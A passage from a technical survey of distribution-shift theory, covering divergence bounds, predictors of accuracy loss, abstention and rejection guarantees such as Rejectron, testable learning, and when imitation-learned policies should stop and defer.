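| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No measure was best on all three tasks. Comparing word counts did about as well as comparing DistilBERT's representations, and did better for sentiment. If these are ordinary linear correlations, the best measure accounts for about 23% of the variation in loss for tagging and about 51% for sentiment.

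One difficulty is that a dataset is not always a single domain. Kashyap and colleagues tested whether sentences from one dataset lay closer to each other than to sentences from other datasets, and under most of the measures the groups overlapped. A single distance between two datasets can therefore hide large differences within each.

Sicilia and colleagues compared the HΔH-divergence with a version that holds the trained model fixed, as the disparity discrepancy does. The table gives the rank correlation of each divergence with the absolute difference between source and target error. A correlation of 1 means that ordering the shifts by divergence gives the same order as ordering them by error difference.

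| Data | Worst pair of models | Trained model fixed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Relations between sentences | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Images of objects in several styles | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Digits | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Amazon reviews | −0.05 | 0.41 |

Holding the model fixed should help, because the error is that of one model. It helped in three of the four groups, most clearly for reviews, but made the ranking of the object images much worse. Both columns are approximations, because training may not find the models that disagree most. The figures for all data also include pairs drawn from the same distribution. Divergence and difference in error are both small for these pairs, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

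The correlation of −0.05 for reviews seems to contradict Elsahar and Gallé, who predicted losses on reviews quite well. The results may differ because Elsahar and Gallé fitted a separate line for each source, while Sicilia and colleagues ranked the shifts of many models together. If each model has its own slope, pooling them can hide a relation that holds within each model.

### From artificial to natural shifts

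In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested whether a line fitted on one kind of shift could predict the loss of accuracy on another. They used 12 kinds of network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each measure, they fitted the line to the loss of accuracy on artificially corrupted images, such as blurred ones, and then predicted the loss on other corruptions and on six natural shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames.

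One of the measures was the Fréchet distance, which Deng and Zheng had also used to predict accuracy. It compares the two domains by the averages of a network's features and by how those features vary together. Another was the difference of confidences, the network's average confidence on source images minus its average confidence on target images. The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points.

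| Basis of the prediction | Other corruptions | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming no loss | 33 | 23 |
| Average confidence, with no fitting | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Domain classifier | below 7.6 | about 23 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | above 9.2 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 |

On new corruptions, the Fréchet distance predicted error as well as any other measure. On natural shifts, it did worse than using the network's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy, and the domain classifier was hardly better than assuming no drop in accuracy. Nearly all of these measures would have looked reliable if they had been tested only on corruptions.

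The difference of confidences carried over much better. It worked fairly well even without labelled shifts, with an average error of 7.2 points when the fall in confidence was used as the estimate of the fall in accuracy. However, it depends on the network becoming less confident when it is wrong. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong, the method's predictions were off by 38.9 points on average. Fitting the line to natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced this to 29.3 points.

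### Why a correlation holds within one family of shifts

Suppose the target matches the source except that a share s of it comes from some new distribution B. The disagreement of every pair of models then changes in proportion to s, and therefore the divergence does too. The error of any fixed model h also changes in proportion to s. Dividing one by the other gives

ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) = k · ½ d_HΔH(S, T), where k = (ε_B(h) − ε_S(h)) / ½ d_HΔH(S, B)

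The slope k is the same for every s, so divergence and loss of accuracy lie on a straight line through the origin. But k depends on both the model and B, and it cannot be determined from unlabelled data, so methods that fit a line need labelled shifts. A corruption that grows stronger also has a single cause that grows, so the loss can be expected to grow with it, although the corruption is not exactly a mixture of this kind.

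In the invented mailbox, whether divergence tracks error depends on the filter. Filters h and h′ agree on all source mail. If family photos make up 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of a new user's mail, and the rest resembles the source, half the divergence equals the share of photos. Filter h marks every photo as spam, so its error also equals that share, and error against half the divergence has a correlation and slope of 1. Filter h′ sorts photos correctly, so its error stays the same across the four shifts and the slope is 0.

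Now suppose we add four users whose mail contains the same shares of appointment reminders instead of photos, and that filter h sorts reminders correctly while h′ marks them as spam. For these users, half the divergence again runs from 0.1 to 0.4, but the error of h stays at 0. The correlation over all eight users falls to 0.38. When half the divergence is 0.4, the best-fitting line predicts an error of 20%, but the actual error is 40% for the user with photos and 0 for the user with reminders.

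One of the two filters is perfect in each of the eight cases, so λ is always 0. A stable λ is therefore not enough to preserve the correlation between divergence and error. If λ also varies, the correlation weakens further. For example, a user who receives the same mix of mail as everyone else but regards newsletters as spam raises the error of filter h from 0 to 20%, even though the divergence is 0.

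Two real datasets can also differ in ways that a particular measure does not capture. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) tested models on new questions resembling those of SQuAD, a standard reading test. In one comparison, models lost an average of 14.0 points on F1, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one. The new sets had a different mix of answer types, but this explained little of the drop in F1. The drop was proportionally smaller on questions where the human annotators agreed about the answer, which suggests that the questions' difficulty or ambiguity matters more than the mix of answer types.

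### When training itself reduces the divergence

Correlations measured on ordinary models may also fail for models trained to make the divergence small. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, varied the depth of DANN's encoder, the part of the network that computes the representation. On product reviews, object photographs and digits, target error fell and then rose as they added layers. With plain digits as the source and digits blended into photographs as the target, the deeper encoders raised target error by up to 19.8% compared with the best depth. Depth affected source error much less.

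A deeper encoder can align the domains in more ways, including some that reverse the classes, as in Zhao and colleagues' example with shifted intervals. In a similar example by Chuang and colleagues, a simple linear map leaves a small divergence and gives the lowest possible target error, while a more complicated map removes the divergence but misclassifies every target point. Choosing the map with the smaller divergence would therefore select the second one.

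Sicilia and colleagues saw a related conflict when they trained DANN on digits. As the trained networks moved further from the prior, the estimated λ fell, but DANN reduced the divergence less.

Chuang and colleagues therefore estimate error from disagreement instead. They collect adaptation models that do well on the source and align the domains, and find the one that disagrees most with the model under test on target data. For any set P of such check models,

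ε_T(h) ≤ max ε_T(h, h′) + min ε_T(h′), both over h′ in P

They report more accurate estimates than earlier methods gave. The first term needs no labels, but the second is the target error of the best check model, which nobody can measure without labels. The estimate therefore depends on at least one of the adaptation models performing well on the target data.

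## What the bounds imply for using unfamiliar inputs as a warning

A system that asks for help with unfamiliar inputs judges each input separately, whereas the bounds limit a model's average error over a whole domain. A target domain can therefore consist entirely of familiar inputs and still have a high divergence from the source.

### One input and a whole distribution

In the earlier example with source inputs uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs uniform on [0.9, 1], half the divergence for thresholds is 0.9. But every target input has close neighbours in the source, so a novelty score based on distance to the training data would flag none of them. The divergence is high because the target has no inputs below 0.9, and a model cannot make mistakes on those missing inputs.

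The opposite happens in the example with even and odd third decimals. Half the divergence is only 0.002, but no target input can occur in the source. A detector that checks for exact matches would flag every target input, while one that measures distance would flag none.

A model can have a high error rate on familiar inputs if the target concentrates on the few that it gets wrong. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, built such a target from handwritten letters. They took one misclassified image of each of eight letters, made 3,000 almost identical copies of each image, and mixed the copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from source data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 77% in this test, compared with 0.8% in another test that used capitals instead of the copies. Each copy looked much like an ordinary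 letter, and only the number of copies was unusual. A classifier that learned to tell the unlabelled test images from the training images could reject the copies and few ordinary letters.

### A novelty detector is a domain classifier

A novelty score with a cut-off divides inputs into flagged and unflagged ones, which makes it a domain classifier. Suppose it flags 3% of source inputs and 80% of target inputs. If some pair of models in H disagrees on exactly the flagged inputs, half the divergence is at least 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77, so the three-term bound cannot be below 77%. If it flagged all target inputs and no source inputs, then under the same assumption half the divergence would be 1 and the bound would be vacuous.

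The better a detector separates new data from old, the weaker the guarantee for the new data. Perfect detection makes the bound vacuous, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong, because a vacuous bound is compatible with any error rate, including zero. In one of the earlier threshold problems, half the divergence was 0.95 and the trained model still classified every target input correctly.

A detector can react to features that the model ignores, so the differences it finds may not matter to the model. For example, a detector that reads dates would flag all of this year's mail, even though the spam filter in the earlier example reads only words. Johansson and colleagues note that inputs with many dimensions often contain details that distinguish the domains but are irrelevant to the label, and that overlap between domains becomes less likely as the number of dimensions grows. Running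 the detector on the model's representation removes some of these details, but it can also hide a real change if the representation has dropped a feature that determines the label.

Johansson and colleagues also argue for measuring how much of the target's support the source's support covers, instead of how much the densities differ. By that measure the narrow slice is no problem, since the source covers all of it.

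### What abstention can guarantee

Coverage, unlike the divergence, allows a guarantee when the model can defer on unfamiliar inputs. An input counts as familiar if its density ratio is at most a chosen number B. The model acts on familiar inputs and defers to somebody else on the rest. If each input has the same label in both domains, the earlier density-ratio bound applies to the familiar inputs, so the model acts and is wrong on at most a fraction B · ε_S(h) of all target inputs. This holds even if the ratio is infinite on some unfamiliar inputs.

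Suppose the source error is 1%, B is 5, and 8% of target inputs are unfamiliar. If the model abstains on the unfamiliar inputs, it acts wrongly on at most 5% of all target inputs, or about 5.4% of the 92% on which it acts. Without abstention, it could also be wrong on the entire unfamiliar 8%, which raises the limit to 13% of all target inputs.

The choice of B determines how much the system defers. The following figures extend the invented example.

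| Largest ratio accepted | Target inputs deferred | Limit on target inputs acted on wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 8% | 5% |
| 20 | 3% | 10% |
| No limit | 0% | 13% |

In the third row, B times the source error is 20%. But raising B from 5 to 20 lets the model act on only another 5% of target inputs, so errors on those inputs can add at most 5 percentage points to the 5% limit at B = 5.

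The guarantee fails if labels change. Newsletters in the example mailbox have a density ratio of 1.5, so the filter acts on them. If the new user considers them spam, the filter is wrong on 30% of the mail, and no cut-off above 1.5 prevents this.

It can also fail if the ratio is wrong. If a domain classifier is trained on equal numbers of samples from both domains and gives an input a probability p of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). A cut-off of 5 corresponds to a probability of about 83%, but at 95% the ratio is 19, so a small error in a high probability causes a large error in the ratio. If the detector misses a quarter of the unfamiliar inputs in the example, the limit rises from 5% to 7%.

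Mistakes on familiar inputs remain even when the labels and the ratio are right. If the filter misclassifies every message of one kind and no others, and that kind makes up 1% of source mail and 5% of target mail, its target error is 5%, and abstention prevents none of those mistakes. The bound also multiplies any uncertainty about the source error by B. If the provider found 20 mistakes in 2,000 messages, the true rate could plausibly be 1.5%, which would raise the limit from 5% to 7.5%.

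Most novelty scores do not estimate the density ratio, because they use only source data. A kind of message that makes up 0.1% of a large training set may have hundreds of examples there and so look familiar. If it grows to 20% of the target, its density ratio is 200, and the model could be wrong on all of these messages while having a source error of only 0.1%. A strange message that is equally rare in both domains has a ratio of 1, so flagging it does not improve the guarantee.

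### A bound with a separate term for what the source lacks

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound with a similar division. It concerns the average error of models that one picks at random from a weighted collection:

average target error ≤ ½ d_T + β_q · e_S^(1 − 1/q) + η

Here d_T is the rate at which two randomly chosen models disagree on the target, and e_S is the rate at which both are wrong on the source. The factor β_q is an average of the density ratio r, the q-th root of E_S[r^q]. As q grows, β_q approaches the largest ratio within the source's support. The last term, η, is the share of the target outside that support, multiplied by the highest error that any model in H has there.

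The proof splits the average error into half the disagreement plus the rate of shared mistakes, as Breitholtz and Johansson's additive bound does. The learner can measure disagreement directly on the target. For shared mistakes, the proof multiplies the source rate by the density ratio. Outside the source's support, there is no source rate to multiply, so the proof assumes the worst case.

For a collection of one model, the disagreement is zero and e_S is that model's source error, here 1%. If the largest ratio is 5 and 8% of the target lies outside the support, the bound is 0 + 5 × 1% + 8% = 13%, as before. Several models with the same average source error might have a disagreement of 4% on the target and a rate of shared mistakes of 0.5% on the source. The bound is then 4%/2 + 5 × 0.5% + 8% = 12.5%. Germain and colleagues use the collection as a majority vote, whose error can be up to twice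 the average.

A smaller q helps when a tiny region has a very high ratio. In an earlier example, the ratio was about 101 in a region with 0.01% of source inputs and about 0.99 elsewhere. If shared mistakes occur on 0.5% of source inputs, the middle term is about 50% using the largest ratio and 10% using q = 2.

The bound stays valid when labels change, because its ratio compares pairs of inputs and labels. The source contains no newsletters labelled "spam", so any in the target count towards η. The learner cannot detect this increase in η from unlabelled data, but under covariate shift it can try to estimate both the ratio and η from unlabelled inputs.

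Germain and colleagues leave η out of their training method because it doesn't depend on how the learner weights the models. A system that can abstain can remove η by deferring on every input outside the source's support.

### Learning which inputs to reject

Density ratios are hard to estimate and do not depend on what the models can do. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid them with a method called Rejectron, which uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It assumes that the class H contains the correct labelling function and that this function is the same in both domains.

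1. Train a model h that makes no mistakes on the source data.
2. Find the model in H that agrees with h on all the source data and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining target inputs as possible.
3. Reject every input on which the two models disagree.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no such model disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the target inputs.

The search resembles training a critic in the disagreement tests, but it is used to decide which inputs to reject. When it stops, the inputs that h gets wrong and the method accepts make up at most a share ε of the sampled target inputs. If they made up more, the correct labelling function, which also fits all the source data, would have been a valid choice in step 2, and the search would have continued. Each round removes more than a share ε of the target inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The method never rejects a training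 input, so it rejects few future source inputs if the sample is large enough for the class.

The earlier worked example shows how Rejectron differs from flagging unfamiliar inputs. The source is on [0, 1], the target is on [0.5, 1.5], and the correct label is 1 from 0.6 upwards. Half the target lies above 1, outside the source. If H contains only thresholds, a competitor that fits the source data must have its cut-off near 0.6, so it also outputs 1 for everything above 1. Rejectron therefore rejects almost nothing, which is appropriate because these thresholds label the inputs above 1 correctly. If H instead contains models that output 1 on a single interval, one interval can end at 1 and another at 1.5. Both models fit the source data but disagree above 1, so Rejectron rejects those inputs.

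Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version that uses no labels. It searches for any two models that agree on the source data and disagree on the target, as in the HΔH-divergence, and rejects the inputs where they differ. In the threshold example, it rejects everything above 1, because cut-offs at 1 and 1.5 both label the whole source 0. These rejections are unnecessary because labelled source data rule out both cut-offs.

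The guarantee for Rejectron holds for any pair of input distributions. With n examples from each domain and VC dimension d, it limits the source rejection rate to ε* and the share of target inputs that the model accepts and gets wrong to 2ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

For thresholds, with 10,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 0.094, so the method rejects at most 9.4% of source inputs and gets at most 18.7% of target inputs wrong. For the review classifiers, with a VC dimension of 1,601, an error limit of 10% would take about 98 million examples from each domain. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some problems, any method's errors and rejections together must be of order √(d/n). Reducing that total to ε therefore takes about d/ε² examples, compared with d/ε for learning without a shift. If even the best available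 model is wrong on 1% of each domain, no method can guarantee that errors and source rejections both stay below about 3.5%.

The guarantee limits rejections on the source but not on the target, since it may be right to reject every target input. Goldwasser and colleagues still limit needless rejections on the target. If the method rejects 1% of source inputs, then the target inputs it rejects with a density ratio of at most 5 make up no more than 5% of the target. The calculation is the same as for the abstention guarantee, with rejections in place of mistakes.

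### Accepting or rejecting a whole target

Finding the best model in steps 1 and 2 can take impractically long, even for linear classifiers. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for faster methods by letting the learner reject the target as a whole. If the learner accepts, its model's target error must be at most ε, whatever the target distribution. If source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner must accept. Both requirements must hold with high probability. When no model in H is perfect on both domains, the limit on target error becomes a constant times λ, plus ε. They prove that no learner can avoid the dependence on λ.

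One of their methods computes the average of every product of up to k features in the target sample and rejects if any average is too far from its value under the source distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the labelled source data and predicts with the polynomial's sign. When the averages match, the average squared difference between two such polynomials is about the same in both domains. With 100 features and k = 4, there are about 4.6 million products to compare.

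Another of their methods runs in polynomial time for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, if the source inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. All known algorithms for computing the discrepancy distance take exponential time, even for linear classifiers. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) later gave efficient algorithms for a localised version of that distance. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends testable learning to networks of any fixed depth. When the source inputs are bounded, its run times match the best known for learning without a shift.

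The trade-off for this speed is that the learner may reject a target after any change in the input distribution, even one that leaves the model's error at zero. It is required to accept only when the source and target input distributions are identical. For example, if the source covers [0, 1] and the target is the slice [0.9, 1], the test of averages would reject the target because the average input rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

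An alarm about the whole target can still help to identify individual inputs to reject. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that when a learner rejects a target sample, it has distinguished that sample from a source sample. If the learner used m inputs, one can extract a rule that distinguishes single inputs with an advantage of order 1/m over guessing. Combining many such rules divides the inputs into regions. In some regions, the learner accepts and supplies a model. Others contain almost only target inputs, and the system rejects those inputs. Regions with almost only source inputs hardly matter for target error.

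Rejecting whole targets and rejecting single inputs are computationally equivalent if the method must work for every source distribution. In that case, both are believed to be intractable even for linear classifiers. Both become tractable for linear classifiers if, before seeing the target data, the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice. So asking for help can be useful during training as well as afterwards.

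*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster way to reject single inputs when the source has a known, well-behaved distribution. For rules that are satisfied when every condition in at least one of s lists holds, the exponent in the run time falls from roughly √s to about the square of log s. The method repeatedly removes regions where the target has far more inputs than the source. It does not require the remaining target to have the same averages as the source, which would be impossible for a slice.

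Their guarantee also covers classes without a perfect model. Let λ_S and λ_T be the source and target errors of the best joint model. If the method may reject a share η of source inputs, now using η for this rate, the share of target inputs that it accepts and gets wrong is at most

λ_T + (λ_S + lowest source error in H) / η + ε

Suppose all three error rates are 0.5%. The limit is 10.5% plus ε if the method may reject 10% of source inputs, and 50.5% plus ε if it may reject only 2%. The factor 1/η has the same effect as B in the abstention guarantee, so a method that rarely rejects source inputs has a much weaker guarantee on the target.

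*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightened the guarantee for accepted targets. For each model f in H, it subtracts f's source error from f's disagreement with the trained model on the target. The target error is at most the largest such difference plus λ. In the worked example with a target on [0.5, 1.5], the threshold at 1.5 disagrees with the trained threshold on 85% of the target and is wrong on 40% of the source. This lowers the bound from 55% to 45%, while the true target error is 5%.

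### Policies that act in sequence

All these guarantees assume a fixed target, but a system that acts changes the inputs it meets next. Imitation learning, for example, trains a policy on recordings of an expert. The source consists of the situations the expert reached, while the target consists of those the policy reaches by its own actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that mistakes then compound, with a bound on the extra loss that grows as the square of the number of steps.

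Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability 0.1% at each step in situations the expert encounters, and a task has 100 steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would make 0.1 mistakes per task on average. If the first mistake instead leads to unfamiliar situations in which every later action is wrong, the average is about 4.9. For 200 steps it is about 18.8, nearly four times as many. A low error rate in the expert's situations is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes the policy will make in a long task, and a divergence measured before deployment may not apply to the situations the policy creates.

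Stopping at the right moment prevents later mistakes. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this setting. The learner has recordings of what an expert saw and did in one environment, but only of what the expert saw in a new one. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows what drivers saw but not how they steered. The method picks a policy that matches all the recorded actions and a small set of other policies that also match them. It follows the first policy and stops as soon as one of the others would act differently.

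A small set of checking policies is enough. If the expert were a random draw from the same pool as K checking policies, each of the K + 1 would be equally likely to be the first to depart from the policy in use. The expert would then depart before all the others with probability at most 1/(K + 1), or 5% for K = 19. Goel and colleagues use a minimax argument to extend this to any expert in the class that matches the recordings.

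Applying Rejectron separately to every step would require recordings in proportion to the square of the number of steps. The paper's method avoids this growth if the total cost of a task is bounded and the policy uses the same rule at each step. For 100 steps, it needs about 10,000 times fewer recordings, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee limits the policy's extra cost before it stops and how often it stops in the original environment, but sets no general limit on how often the policy stops in the new one.

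Goel and colleagues also analyse handing control to the expert, and they include the loss over the rest of the task. This matters for a car that hands over to its driver, because a policy that performs well until it stops may still leave the driver in a position they cannot recover from.

### Whether to defer on unfamiliar inputs

An unfamiliar input is best understood as one for which the source data provide no evidence that the model performs well. The model may still be right, for example because it has the correct functional form or ignores the feature that changed. Whether to defer depends on the consequences of an error and of deferring, and on what else is known about the model.

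In the earlier example of a spam filter with a human sorter, deferring a message adds as much loss as a 5% chance of error, of which 3% is the penalty for asking. Suppose 8% of messages are unfamiliar and the filter is either right on all of them or wrong on all of them. Deferring them reduces loss over all mail by 7.6 percentage points if the filter is wrong and increases it by 0.4 points if the filter is right. Deferring is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the filter is wrong on these messages is above 5%. If the penalty for asking were 40% instead of 3%, that probability would have to be above 42%.

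The case for deferring is therefore strong when requests take little effort to handle and mistakes are serious or irreversible. But the bound doesn't give the probability of failure, and treating the bound's limit of 100% as a forecast would make the system defer far too often. Evidence from similar shifts with known labels, where it exists, is a better guide.

A poor detector can make deferring more harmful than acting. If the detector reacts to dates, it sends all of this year's mail to the human. If the filter is still wrong on only 1% of messages, this raises the average loss per message from 1% to 5%. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a system may also abstain more often for groups that are rare in its training data, and that abstention gives designers an excuse not to collect better data. They advise against using their own method to classify gender from photographs of faces, a task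 on which commercial systems were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin.

Requests also produce the target labels that the bounds lack. If the filter correctly classifies 60 randomly chosen messages of an unfamiliar kind, its error on that kind is below 5% with 95% confidence, and the system can stop asking about it. But a system that asks only about unfamiliar inputs will never detect that the labels of familiar ones have changed, so it also needs to check some familiar inputs at random. If newsletters make up 30% of the new user's mail, a random check of 20 messages would include about six, enough to show that this user considers them spam.
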